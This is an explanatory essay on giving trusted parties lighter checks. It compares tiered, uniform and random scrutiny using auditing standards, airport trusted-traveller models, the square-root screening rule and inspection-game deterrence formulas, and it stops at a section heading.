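# Lighter checks for trusted parties: when they leave a gap an adversary can use, and when random or uniform checks do better

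## What trust-tiered scrutiny is and how it can leave a blind spot

Trust-tiered scrutiny means checking some people, accounts or systems less often or less closely because someone has already judged them trustworthy. An auditor looks quickly at a company's low-risk accounts and uses the time saved to examine the risky ones. A frequent flyer who has passed a background check goes through lighter airport security. A long-serving employee can approve payments that a new colleague would have to take to a manager. Border agencies and operators of AI systems make similar arrangements.

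Trusted parties get lighter checks nearly always because there isn't enough capacity to check everyone thoroughly. A scrutiny budget is the fixed amount of checking (hours, inspections, reviews) that has to cover everyone, so an hour spent on an honest party can't be spent on anyone else. In *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011) explain that if airport screeners spend less effort on travellers whom a background check has confirmed as low-risk, they can spend more on those they know nothing about. In American auditing, matching scrutiny to risk is a duty. Under *AS 2301*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), auditors should gather more persuasive evidence the higher they judge the risk to be.

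The trusted tier is the group that receives lighter checks. Under uniform scrutiny, everyone faces the same checking rate and depth, whatever their record. Random scrutiny means choosing by chance whom or what to check, so that no one can predict it; the odds may be equal for all or differ between groups. An inspector who draws one firm in five by lot is using scrutiny that is both uniform and random. If the inspector instead checks a fifth of the firms each year in alphabetical order, the rate is still uniform, but any firm can work out when its turn will come.

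### Honest errors stay put and wrongdoers may not

Whether tiering is wise depends largely on what the checker hopes to find. Honest mistakes don't depend on where the checks fall. A clerk who mistypes an invoice would make the same mistake whichever accounts the auditor skipped. Past errors are therefore a fair guide to where the next ones will be, and it makes sense to check those places most closely.

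An adaptive wrongdoer learns how checks are allocated and changes place, timing or method in response. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, a study of risk-based auditing, describes the simplest case, in which managers who know that auditors concentrate on high-risk accounts can put false figures in the accounts that auditors consider safe. If auditors overlook this, fraud in those accounts could be much more common than their risk assessments suggest.

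Auditing rules also distinguish fraud from error by intent. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards are used in more than 130 jurisdictions, does so in its revised fraud standard, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), which applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The standard cautions that procedures that work well against error may fail against fraud. Auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, and more likely still to miss fraud by management, because managers can often alter the records or override the controls that would stop anyone else. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, warns auditors against planning around the risk of error and overlooking fraud.

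Detection probability is the chance that a given violation is caught. It depends on the chance that someone checks and the chance that the check succeeds. If an auditor opens half the files in a category and recognises four out of five forgeries among the files opened, the detection probability for a forgery is 40%. A blind spot is a place where the detection probability is low and an adaptive wrongdoer can know or guess that it is low. Every inspection scheme has weak areas, but a wrongdoer cannot target one without some idea of where it is. A trusted tier usually gives them that idea. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted of a trial at Boston's Logan Airport that anyone who obtained the trusted traveller's card would know in advance that they would get lighter screening (Schneier (2004), in *An Easy Path for Terrorists*).

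### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 parties, 900 trusted and 100 untrusted, and a budget of 200 checks. Ten of the parties are wrongdoers. For simplicity, assume that every check on a wrongdoer detects the wrongdoing.

Under tiered scrutiny, the inspectors check all 100 untrusted parties and use the remaining 100 checks on 11% of the trusted tier. Under uniform scrutiny, they check 20% of everyone. The uniform scheme catches two of the ten wrongdoers on average, whichever tier they are in, while the number the tiered scheme catches depends on how many are in each tier.

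| Wrongdoers in the untrusted group | Wrongdoers in the trusted tier | Tiered scrutiny catches | Uniform scrutiny catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 8.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.1 | 2 |

Tiering catches four times as many wrongdoers as a scheme that ignores trust if the prior judgement of whom to trust is good and nobody changes their behaviour in response to it. If all ten wrongdoers are in the trusted tier, tiering catches about half as many as the other scheme.

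Tiering does better in the table than the phrase "blind spot" might suggest. Starting from the top row, seven of the eight untrusted wrongdoers would have to move into the trusted tier before uniform checking did as well. Most ordinary offenders will not manage that, or will not bother. But suppose one of the ten wrongdoers is far more capable than the rest and has made sure to be in the trusted tier. The tiered scheme can still catch eight of the others, but its chance of catching this one is 11%, against 20% under uniform checking. A programme can find much more wrongdoing and still be worse at finding the case that matters most, so stakes and deterrence need separate treatment.

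The 11% chance of detecting a trusted wrongdoer also assumes that the inspectors draw a new random sample of 100 trusted parties each year. If they visit the same 100 every year, the other 800 face no checks and will eventually notice. Drawing at random from all 900 provides a random floor, which is a minimum rate of unpredictable checks that applies even to the most trusted parties. The PCAOB tells auditors to do something similar by making some of their testing unpredictable from year to year, for instance by testing accounts they could have skipped under their own risk assessment or by arriving unannounced. It sets no minimum rate for such tests, so the size of the floor depends on the auditor.

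### The break-even rule

The schemes tie in the third row of the table because the untrusted group there contains a tenth of the wrongdoers and a tenth of all parties.

Call the closely watched group's share of the population *w* and its share of the wrongdoers *q*. Inspectors check the watched group at rate *a* and the trusted tier at a lower rate *b*. Tiered scrutiny then catches a fraction *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* of the wrongdoers. The same budget spread evenly gives everyone a checking rate of *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*, and that is also the fraction of wrongdoers that uniform scrutiny catches. Subtract the uniform fraction from the tiered one and what remains is

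(*q* − *w*) × (*a* − *b*).

Since *a* is larger than *b*, the sign depends only on whether *q* exceeds *w*. So when each check is equally effective, tiering beats uniform checking only if the closely watched group makes up a larger share of the wrongdoers than of the population. In the example that share is 10%. A wider gap between the two checking rates makes the gain or loss bigger but doesn't change which scheme does better.

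The share *q* has to be measured after the wrongdoers have adapted, but the available figures usually come from before. An agency that introduces tiering based on last year's offenders knows the old *q*. If the offenders then move, the agency may not be able to tell from its own results. In the example, its catch would fall from about eight to about one, which looks a lot like a drop in wrongdoing.

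In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) found an early form of the rule in the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US aviation regulator deployed in 1999 to pick out passengers for closer inspection. In their illustration, an airport has the staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. It can choose them all at random, or it can search the 6% with the highest threat scores and choose another 2% at random. Profiling does better only if a terrorist's chance of landing in the high-scoring group is above 6%, which is the break-even rule with *w* at 6%. A terrorist who knows that the profile passes over them faces a 2% chance of a thorough search, compared with 8% under purely random selection.

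They also explained how a group could learn this. Passengers can tell when guards unpack their bags or ask extra questions, so the group sends a member on an ordinary flight, carrying nothing prohibited, to see whether the system singles them out. If it does, the group tries someone else, until it finds a member who passes every time without extra checks. Keeping the profile secret gives little protection, because the group never needs to learn what is in it.

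Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded from this that any such system is bound to be less secure than random selection, but that is too strong. The argument holds only if the organisation can spare several members, searches are visible, and scores stay much the same from one flight to the next. They grant that even a crude profile may catch many terrorists who act alone, and against them *q* could be well above 6%.

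The threshold can also move either way if checks are not equally effective. Suppose that a check on a trusted wrongdoer succeeds only half as often as a check on an untrusted one, perhaps because the trusted one knows the procedures. The checks that uniform scrutiny moves into the trusted tier then achieve less, and the break-even share in the example drops from 10% to about 5%. Tiering looks better, but only because both schemes now do badly against trusted wrongdoers. Where the tiers differ in the depth of their checks, the threshold tends to rise. The second ten minutes spent on a suitcase usually reveal less than the first ten, so taking time from the trusted lane loses more detection there than it adds elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues include this effect in their model of a trusted-traveller lane.

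### Three routes into the trusted tier

*q* falls only if wrongdoers end up among the trusted. Jackson and colleagues describe three ways terrorists might do this at an airport. With small changes, these also apply to auditors and employers.

One way for an adversary to get the lighter checks is to pass the vetting. Schneier imagines a plotter with six recruits who all apply for a trusted traveller's card. The plotter sends the three who receive it on the mission. Even if the vetting was right to reject the other three, it helped the plotter by showing which recruits would face lighter checks.

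A wrongdoer can also use or deceive someone who is already trusted. In 1986 Nezar Hindawi hid a time bomb in the hand luggage of his girlfriend, who knew nothing about it. The Provisional IRA forced people with legitimate access to a site to carry weapons past its guards. Better vetting doesn't help much in such cases, because the person carrying the bomb is who they appear to be. Jackson and colleagues argue that keeping some real screening in the trusted lane does help. In workplaces, outsiders usually persuade the trusted person. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers roughly 1,100 malicious insiders, of whom outsiders had recruited or induced 157, or 14%.

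The last route is for someone who was honest when vetted to turn later. This seems to be by far the most common route among employees. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) reports that 76% of the insider cases in its 2013 study were self-initiated, meaning that people saw an opportunity once they were in the job, while 6% were deliberate infiltration. The 6% may be too low, because the study covers only cases that came to light, and a well-prepared infiltrator is probably harder to find than an employee who gave in to temptation. The figures also describe organisations in general, and a target that attracts patient, well-funded opponents could see a different mix.

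### What the trust rests on

Each route exploits a weakness in the grounds for trust, which are usually identity, vetting or a track record. Any of these can be faked or become outdated.

Identity is the easiest to fake. In December 1999 Ahmed Ressam left Canada with explosives in his car, planning to attack Los Angeles airport. The French and Canadian authorities wanted him, but he travelled as Benni Noris, and the background check found nothing because nobody had linked that name to him. Chakrabarti and Strauss write that he failed because a customs officer, Diana Dean, thought he seemed nervous and decided on a fuller search, even though his papers appeared to be in order.

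Vetting shows an employer or an airport what someone was like on the day of the check. Jackson and colleagues note that existing vetting programmes repeated their background checks anywhere from every five years to never. Even an annual check gives an attacker a year to plan if the date is fixed. They suggest repeating the checks once or twice a year at partly random times, which shortens the time an attacker has to plan and makes it hard to predict. This could also double or triple the cost per member.

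Long-serving employees also commit fraud, even though a track record looks like a sturdier basis for trust because it takes years to build. In a study of finance-sector fraud cases reported by Infosecurity Magazine, employees had been in the job for more than five years on average before they turned to fraud, and it took another 32 months for anyone to find out. Professional Security reports a similar pattern, with an average of 6.5 years' service by the time the employer discovered the fraud. These figures show that many frauds come from people whose record had given no cause for concern. They don't show that long service makes people dishonest, which one could judge only by knowing how long their honest colleagues had stayed.

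The IAASB has become warier of track records for much the same reason. Its old fraud standard required auditors to stay sceptical despite their past experience of the managers' honesty and integrity. The new one drops the reference to past experience. According to the staff paper *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), there was concern that even mentioning past experience might weaken auditors' scepticism, and the board wants them to approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes".

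A clean record in a trusted tier can also result from a lack of checks. In the example, a trusted party has an 11% chance of being checked each year. If inspectors draw the names afresh each year, a given party has about a 55% chance of going five years without a check, so more than half of the five-year clean records in that tier would belong to parties that nobody checked.

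## Calculations that take the wrongdoers' behaviour as given

The break-even rule compares two ways of spreading one round of checks over two groups. Many inspectors could instead use a degree of suspicion for each individual and keep checking until they find the person they are after. William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out how often they should then check each person. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press (2009) showed that checking people in proportion to how suspicious they are takes just as long on average as ignoring suspicion altogether.

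### The square-root rule

Suppose one of *N* people is a wrongdoer, and the inspectors know each person's probability of being the wrongdoer. They pick someone by chance, check them and return them to the pool, so they may pick the same person again. Press was thinking of places like airport checkpoints, where guards keep no record of whom their colleagues searched last week. For now, assume the inspectors always recognise the wrongdoer when they check them.

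Call person *i*'s probability of being the wrongdoer *p*ᵢ, and the chance that any given check falls on that person *c*ᵢ. Each set of numbers adds up to 1. If person *i* is the wrongdoer, it takes 1/*c*ᵢ checks on average to reach them, just as it takes six rolls on average to throw a six. The inspectors don't know who the wrongdoer is, so they have to weight each of these waits by its probability. The expected number of checks is

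Σ *p*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ.

The inspectors want to make this as small as possible while keeping the *c*ᵢ adding up to 1. The usual tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that brings the constraint into the sum, and the blog post *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?* sets out the steps in a few lines. Add λ(Σ *c*ᵢ − 1) to the expression above, differentiate with respect to each *c*ᵢ and set the result to zero:

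−*p*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ² + λ = 0.

This gives *c*ᵢ = √(*p*ᵢ/λ), so each person's checking rate is proportional to the square root of their probability. Scaling the rates so that they add up to 1 gives

*c*ᵢ = √*p*ᵢ / Σ √*p*ⱼ,

and the expected number of checks is then (Σ √*p*ᵢ)². The quantity *p*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ² is what the inspectors save by moving a sliver more of their checking to person *i*. It shrinks with the square of the rate, so there is little to gain from still more attention to someone they already check often. At the best split the saving is the same for everyone. Inspectors should check someone nine times as suspect as the average traveller only three times as often, to take the example in Scientific American's *Face Value*.

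If the inspectors check people in exact proportion to suspicion, so that *c*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ, every term in the first sum is 1 and the total is *N*. If they check everyone at the same rate, *c*ᵢ is 1/*N* and the total is again *N*.

In this version of the earlier example, only one of the 1,000 parties is a wrongdoer, and each of the 100 untrusted parties is nine times as likely to be the wrongdoer as each of the 900 trusted parties. There is then a 50% chance that the wrongdoer is in the untrusted group.

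| How inspectors choose | Share of checks on the untrusted group | Average checks if the wrongdoer is untrusted | Average checks if the wrongdoer is trusted | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds for everyone | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 50% | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| By the square root of suspicion | 25% | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |

Proportional checking finds an untrusted wrongdoer very quickly, but it wastes many checks. About 500 of every 1,000 checks fall on the same 100 parties, so at least 400 of those are repeat checks on parties that inspectors have already cleared. A trusted wrongdoer goes undetected for 1,800 checks on average. John Knowles, an economist who has published widely on racial profiling, told Scientific American that earlier research had tended to assume this problem away.

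ASIS's *Traditional Profiling Ineffective, Study Says* (2009), written for security managers, summarised the result as showing that profiling is no better than random screening. That is true when people are checked in exact proportion to suspicion. But the square-root rule also uses a profile, and in the example it saves a fifth of the checks. Press doubted that such a gain would justify the social harm of profiling people by ethnicity, though that judgement is separate from the mathematics.

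### Wrong profiles, poor memories and missed detections

The saving depends on the probabilities being right. Suppose the profile in the example is worthless and the wrongdoer is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 parties. Uniform checking still takes 1,000 checks on average, while the square-root rule takes 1,120 and proportional checking takes 1,640. The square-root rule does better than uniform checking only if the probability that the wrongdoer is in the untrusted group is above 25%. For proportional checking, it must be above 50%. Under the break-even rule for a single round of checks, the threshold is only 10%. The threshold is higher in a long search because the average includes the very long waits to catch a wrongdoer whom inspectors seldom check.

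Press later favoured uniform checking for this sort of reason. In UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010), Press calls it "robust against false assumptions" and says that it deters. The claim about deterrence doesn't follow from the calculation, which assumes that nobody responds to the checks. The third numerical column of the table applies to a wrongdoer who has worked their way into the trusted group, and uniform checking is the best of the three there.

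Press also assumes that inspectors can't remember whom they have checked. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, worked through sixteen versions of the problem to see how much such assumptions matter. If inspectors can list everyone and never check the same person twice, they should start with the most suspicious and work down. In the example this takes about 300 checks on average. Keeping a list reduces the number of checks more than having a profile does in this example, since inspectors with a list but no profile need about 500 on average, compared with 800 for those who use a profile with the square-root rule but keep no list.

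Whether a list is possible often depends on practical arrangements. Hoogstrate and Klaassen give the example of a ship with 5,000 containers, one of which holds something illicit. If customs officers can unload the ship and line the containers up on the dock, they can open them in order of suspicion. If they have to decide about each container as it comes off, they again have to check by chance.

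The calculation so far assumes that a check on the wrongdoer always succeeds. If a check on person *i* succeeds with probability *s*ᵢ, the best rate becomes proportional to √(*p*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ), so inspectors should check people more often when their wrongdoing is harder to spot. If checks on trusted parties work only half as well as checks on the others, inspectors should check an untrusted party 2.1 times as often as a trusted one, instead of three times. Under the break-even rule, by contrast, poor checks on trusted parties strengthened the case for tiering. The results differ because in a single round inspectors can spend their effort elsewhere if a check probably won't work, while in a search that continues until it succeeds they can't rule anyone out and have to make up for poor checks by doing more of them.

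Hoogstrate and Klaassen also conclude that if two travellers are equally suspect, the one who flies ten times as often should face a tenth of the checking rate on each trip. The square-root rule sets how many checks a person should get in total, and the frequent flyer has ten times as many chances to get them. This argument for lighter checks on regular travellers doesn't depend on trusting them. However, it works only if a check on one trip is as useful as a check on any other, which isn't true when a bomb is in the luggage on only one trip.

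### When there is only one chance

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng's main objection to Press's rule was that it minimises the time until inspectors find the wrongdoer. That makes sense if the wrongdoer keeps coming back, but an attacker with a bomb passes the checkpoint once. In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, Meng (2012) argued that guards should therefore minimise the chance that the attacker escapes the search that one time. If the probabilities are accurate and there are enough staff to search *M* people, guards should search the *M* most suspicious and nobody else.

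In Meng's example, guards can search 220 of 880 passengers. Forty passengers each have a 1 in 100 chance of being the attacker, 200 have a 1 in 400 chance and 640 have a 1 in 6,400 chance. If the guards choose at random, the attacker escapes the search 75% of the time. Under the square-root rule, they search all of the first group, half of the second and an eighth of the third, and the attacker escapes 33.75% of the time. Searching the 220 likeliest passengers cuts this to 15%. A good profile helps far more in this example than in Press's calculation.

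Meng's scheme, the best for a single pass, leaves all 640 low-suspicion passengers unsearched, along with 20 from the middle group. An attacker in the lowest group has no chance of being searched under this scheme, compared with 12.5% under the square-root rule and 25% under uniform checking. Meng mentions that terrorists may game any non-uniform scheme but leaves this out of the calculation.

The ranking changes if the wrongdoer has to pass many times. Someone whom guards search at rate *c* gets through *L* passes without being searched with probability (1 − *c*) to the power *L*, which is highest for people with low rates. As *L* grows, the rates that minimise the chance of escape move towards uniform checking. In Meng's example, the square-root rule does better than uniform checking for the first 14 passes and worse from the fifteenth. A good profile always remains useful, because the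 best scheme still leaves less than a third of the escape probability that uniform checking does, although uniform checking needs no profile.

So the case for random or uniform checks depends partly on how often the wrongdoer has to risk being checked. Someone who needs to get past the guards only once gets the full benefit of a low rate of checks, while a clerk who steals every month for years runs the risk many times.

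Meng also corrected an error in a 2010 version of the argument, in which Press let the guards search *M* people at a time and multiplied the square-root rates by *M*. This can give probabilities above 1. In the corrected scheme, guards always search the most suspicious people and apply the square-root rule to the others. When there are many guards and the profile distinguishes sharply between people, this comes close to ordinary profiling.

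### A lighter lane at the airport

Press and Meng treat a check as something that a person either gets or doesn't get. In an ordinary airport everyone goes through some screening, and what a trusted-traveller programme changes is how much. Jackson and colleagues modelled this at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, with a curve from the theory of search. If a traveller receives an amount *r* of screening effort, the detection probability is

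1 − e^(−*r*).

Each extra unit of effort catches the same fraction of the attackers who would still have got through, so each unit catches fewer than the last. Experiments on how long screeners look at X-ray images of bags give curves of a similar shape. In the main version of the model, screening without a trusted lane catches 80% of attackers, which corresponds to an *r* of about 1.61. The first quarter of that effort gives a 33% chance of detection. The other three quarters add 47 percentage points, and increasing the total effort by half would add only another 11.

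The total budget stays constant, so screeners move any effort they take from the trusted lane to the public lane. Attackers make 100 of the year's 625 million trips, and 20 of those trips get through without the programme. A share of the public and a share of the attackers apply for trusted status. A background check turns away 70% of the attackers who apply and 20% of the innocent applicants. Attackers who fail it suffer no consequence and go through the public lane.

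For each combination, Jackson and colleagues looked for the cut in trusted screening, up to 75%, that let the fewest attackers through. The table shows how many attackers out of 100 get through with that cut.

| Share of the public applying | No attackers apply | 25% of attackers apply | 50% of attackers apply | All attackers apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 25% | 14.8 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
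| 50% | 8.9 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 |

The combinations fall into four types. When half the public applies and no attackers do, the deepest cut is best, and it more than halves the number of attackers who get through. When a quarter of the public and a quarter of the attackers apply, any cut up to 75% helps, but 56% is best. Going beyond 56% lets more additional attackers through the trusted lane than it stops in the public one.

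Cutting too far is a greater risk in the bottom right corner. The best result there, 19.6 attackers getting through per 100, requires cutting trusted screening by about 16% and lowers the number by less than half an attacker. If the agency cuts trusted screening by more than about a third, the programme does worse than having none, and with a 75% cut about 26 attackers get through. In the remaining type, where 10% of the public and at least half of the attackers apply, no cut helps. With 25% of the attackers applying, a cut of about 4% would in theory reduce the number getting through by a negligible few thousandths of an attacker.

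Jackson and colleagues conclude that an agency should look for conditions in which any cut it might choose does better than no programme. They doubt that it could ever find the exact best cut, because it will never learn from intelligence precisely what fraction of terrorists apply, and it can't adjust screening one percentage point at a time.

The rows of the table refer to trips, and frequent flyers make many of them. Using data from an American airline, the authors estimate that 500,000 to 800,000 of the most frequent travellers would account for 10% of trips, and that reaching 50% would take 10 to 17 million people. A new programme with few members would therefore start in the top row, where the potential gain is smallest and a modest number of attackers is enough to cancel it. The programme might do well later, but only if attackers joined more slowly than the public.

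### Why the trusted lane must be cleaner than it looks

An example worked by hand shows the curve's effect. If half the public applies and the background check wrongly rejects a fifth of them, 40% of travellers use the trusted lane. Suppose the agency cuts their screening by 75%. Their *r* falls from 1.61 to 0.40, and detection in their lane falls from 80% to about 33%. The agency spreads the freed effort over the other 60% of travellers, who each get 50% more screening. Their *r* rises to 2.41, and detection in the public lane to about 91%.

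Now let *a* be the share of attackers in the trusted lane. The programme catches as many attackers as before when

0.33*a* + 0.91(1 − *a*) = 0.80,

which gives an *a* of about 19%. If more than 19% of the attackers are in the trusted lane, the agency would do better to screen everyone alike.

Under the break-even rule, the programme should have kept its advantage until the trusted lane held 40% of the attackers, the same as its share of travellers. The rule assumes that an hour of checking adds as much detection in one group as in the other. If detection rose in a straight line with effort, moving effort between lanes would leave the average detection rate over all travellers at 80%. On this curve the average falls to about 68%, because the trusted lane loses 47 points per traveller and the public lane gains only 11. The programme can make up this 12-point loss only if the trusted lane's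 share of attackers is well below its share of travellers.

The penalty depends on the size of the cut. The same formulas, still with 40% of travellers in the trusted lane, give the following:

| Cut in trusted screening | Detection in the trusted lane | Detection in the public lane | Share of attackers in the trusted lane at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 85% | 32% |
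| 50% | 55% | 88% | 25% |
| 75% | 33% | 91% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% | 93% | 14% |

With a tiny cut the threshold is close to 40%, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Shallow tiering therefore leaves much more room for error than deep tiering. Most of the benefit in the public lane also comes from the early cuts. The first 25% cut adds about five points, and the last adds two.

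Whether a cut helps also depends on how good screening was to begin with. If the baseline were 60% instead of 80%, a 75% cut would help until 27% of the attackers were in the trusted lane. At a baseline of 95%, the limit would be 8%. Jackson and colleagues find the same pattern across their cases. Concentrating effort can gain a lot when screening is poor, but an agency that already catches nearly everyone has little to gain in the public lane and a lot to lose in the trusted one. They tried baselines from 40% to 95% because public information on how well checkpoints perform is patchy.

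An agency could spend the trusted lane's reduced budget on full screening for a random quarter of its travellers and let the rest through unchecked. That costs the same as giving everyone a quarter of the screening, but detection would be 20% instead of 33%. On a smooth curve with diminishing returns, like this one, a light check on everyone detects more than a thorough check on a few. Real screening doesn't always follow such a curve. If only an expensive scanner can find a particular explosive, a quarter-strength check may have no chance of finding it, and fully scanning people chosen at random is then much better than lightly checking everyone.

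### Vetting and the minimum level of screening

An agency can also make the trusted lane safer by keeping attackers out of it. Jackson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a background check that rejects 90% of the attackers who apply instead of 70%, and 10% of innocent applicants instead of 20%. When half the public applies, the best achievable figure falls from 19.6 to 13.3 if all the attackers apply too, but only from 8.9 to 7.5 if none do. Vetting helps most when many attackers try to join, and in that case rejecting a larger share of them helps more than a similar improvement in anything else in the model.

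The authors found no agreement in the literature on the error rates of different kinds of background check, so the 70% and 90% figures are illustrative. They also calculated how good a check would have to be to make a 75% cut safe. When few attackers apply, even a mediocre check is enough. In the most demanding cases, it would have to reject more than 95% of attackers. This might involve fees and intrusive questions, which could put off the ordinary travellers on whom the programme depends.

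The authors cut screening for trusted travellers by at most 75%, to guard against attackers who trick or force honest members into carrying a weapon. The remaining 25% is a minimum depth of screening that every trusted traveller goes through, unlike a random floor. They call the figure "arbitrary" and suggest that varying the remaining screening at random could make a lower floor acceptable, though they don't model this.

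By these formulas, if half the public applies and no attackers are in the trusted lane, removing the floor and all screening there would let through roughly 6.8 attackers in 100 instead of 8.9. If half the attackers apply and 15% of all attackers end up in the trusted lane, 17.6 get through with the floor. Without it, 20.8 get through, which is worse than having no programme. On these numbers, the floor looks like a small sacrifice for protection against attackers in the trusted lane. It probably also has a benefit that the model leaves out, because attackers who expected no screening could bring larger weapons.

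### What lies outside the model

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge how much their curve simplifies. Screening effort changes in steps, such as a metal detector in one lane and a body scanner in another, and extra officers add nothing if they have no work to do. The curve also uses a single detection probability, although detection varies widely between weapons. The constant budget may be the weakest assumption, since an agency can easily use a faster lane to save money. If it cut trusted screening by 75% and did not spend the savings on the public lane, detection there would stay at 80%, and a single attacker in the trusted lane would make the programme a net loss.

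Other omissions make the programme look worse than it might be. In the model, attackers who fail the background check face no penalty, although in practice the police might arrest some of them, and others might not dare to apply. The model also makes the programme look better by assuming that attackers keep coming to the checkpoint even when it would catch nine in ten of them. Some would surely look for another way in, perhaps through airport staff, so the authors describe their estimates of the benefit as best cases.

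Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, treat the checkpoint as one of 18 layers that might stop a bomber, from intelligence work to the chance that the bomb is defective. They estimate that together these layers stop 93.1% of attempts by a determined organisation. Their checkpoint is much weaker than RAND's, stopping 25% of attackers if there is no PreCheck, the American trusted-traveller programme, and 30% if half of all passengers use it. Using 25% instead of 30% lowers the overall figure only to about 92.6%.

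They estimate that PreCheck lowers the detection rate for low-risk passengers by nearly 40% and raises it for high-risk passengers by close to 30%. With half of all passengers in each lane, PreCheck therefore helps until about 43% of attackers are in its lane. The break-even rule gives 50%. The two figures are close because the returns to screening have hardly begun to diminish at a detection rate of 25%, which fits the RAND result that weak screening has more to gain from tiering.

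Stewart and Mueller had little data on how often each layer works, so they based these figures on judgement, choosing phrases such as "probably not" and converting them into percentages (25% in that case). Large changes to the estimates move their overall figure by only a few points, mostly because there are so many other layers. Schneier's *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* (2016) reproduces the summary of an earlier study by the same two researchers, which found that PreCheck improves security by perhaps as much as 1% under most realistic assumptions and worsens it by about 0.1% under the worst. Sending some passengers to the other lane at random made little difference either way, but almost any change at the checkpoint would look small with so many other layers.

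In the RAND model, the share of attackers who apply for trusted status matters more than almost anything else, and the authors had to assume it. They tried values from none to all. In the worked case, the detection rates were 33% in one lane and 91% in the other, and an attacker who could estimate them would have a strong reason to apply.

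## Inspection games: dividing checks against an opponent who reacts

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and another party who has agreed to some rules but may profit from breaking them. Attackers choose where to go based on what they stand to gain and lose, so the model doesn't treat the number in the trusted lane as fixed. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish such games from quality control, where faults are accidental and nobody is trying to hide them.

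The study of inspection games began with arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from a military assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, let the inspector announce a plan in advance. The survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), *Inspection games*, also covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

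### Why a predictable plan fails

Suppose a treaty allows an inspector one visit between January and March. If the visit always comes in February, a violation in January or March carries no risk. Moving the visit to March only changes which months are safe. If the inspector picks the month at random, each month has a one in three chance of a visit, and even an opponent who knows how the month is picked can't tell which one to avoid.

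Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, in which a player sets the probability of each action and then picks one at random. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) applies the idea to computer networks. The attacker knows how likely the defender is to monitor each connection, but has to pick a route without knowing which connections the defender is monitoring at the time.

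### The detection probability that deters

Let *v* be what a party gains from an undetected violation, *F* what it loses if inspectors catch it, and *p* the detection probability. On average, a violation brings

(1 − *p*)*v* − *pF* = *v* − *p*(*v* + *F*).

This is zero when

*p* = *v*/(*v* + *F*),

and at any higher detection probability a violation loses money on average.

Suppose *F* is 10 and wrongdoers gain as much as their victims lose. A manager who can do 10 units of damage then needs a detection probability of 50%, while 17% is enough for a clerk who can do only 2 units.

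Past conduct doesn't appear in the formula. A manager with twenty spotless years and one with a poor record need the same 50% detection probability if they have the same access and the same amount to lose. Organisations tend to give the most access to the people they trust most, so lighter checks for trusted people can be the opposite of what deterrence requires. Trust can still matter indirectly. If the first manager would also lose a good pension, which raises *F* to 30, a detection probability of 25% is enough. Checks that depend on past conduct can also give people more to lose.

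The threshold applies to the chance of detection, so inspectors have to check more often if checks sometimes fail. If four checks in five succeed, they must check the manager 62.5% of the time. If fewer than half succeed, even constant checking won't deter the manager.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control four times out of five. The chance of detecting one deficient control is 32% in a single audit and 69% over three annual audits. By the formula above, a 32% chance deters a company only if it would gain less than about half of what it would lose. A 69% chance can deter a company even if it would gain more than twice what it would lose. But the 69% applies only to a deficiency that lasts all three years, so a company that can break the rules and fix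 the deficiency within a year faces a 32% chance of detection.

The gain from cheating also depends on how hard it is to succeed honestly. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, describe a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate their savings at a cost of 0.2. If the lender detects the lie, the applicant ends up 2 units worse off than if it had worked. Lying saves 0.4, so a 20% chance of detection makes honesty at least as attractive. The applicant lies if the chance is 5% and earns the credential if it is 40%. When checks can also wrongly accuse honest people, the best amount of checking in the paper's model is just enough to deter cheating, because any more only adds false accusations.

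Heavier penalties can replace some of the checking, but by the formula, only the certainty of detection can deter someone with nothing to lose. Inspectors also seldom know *v* and *F*. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) notes that there is little information on how terrorists value different outcomes. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a related dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Administrators wanted to plan inspections across several states using detection probabilities alone, without estimating each state's incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett objected that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

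### Half an inspection for two people

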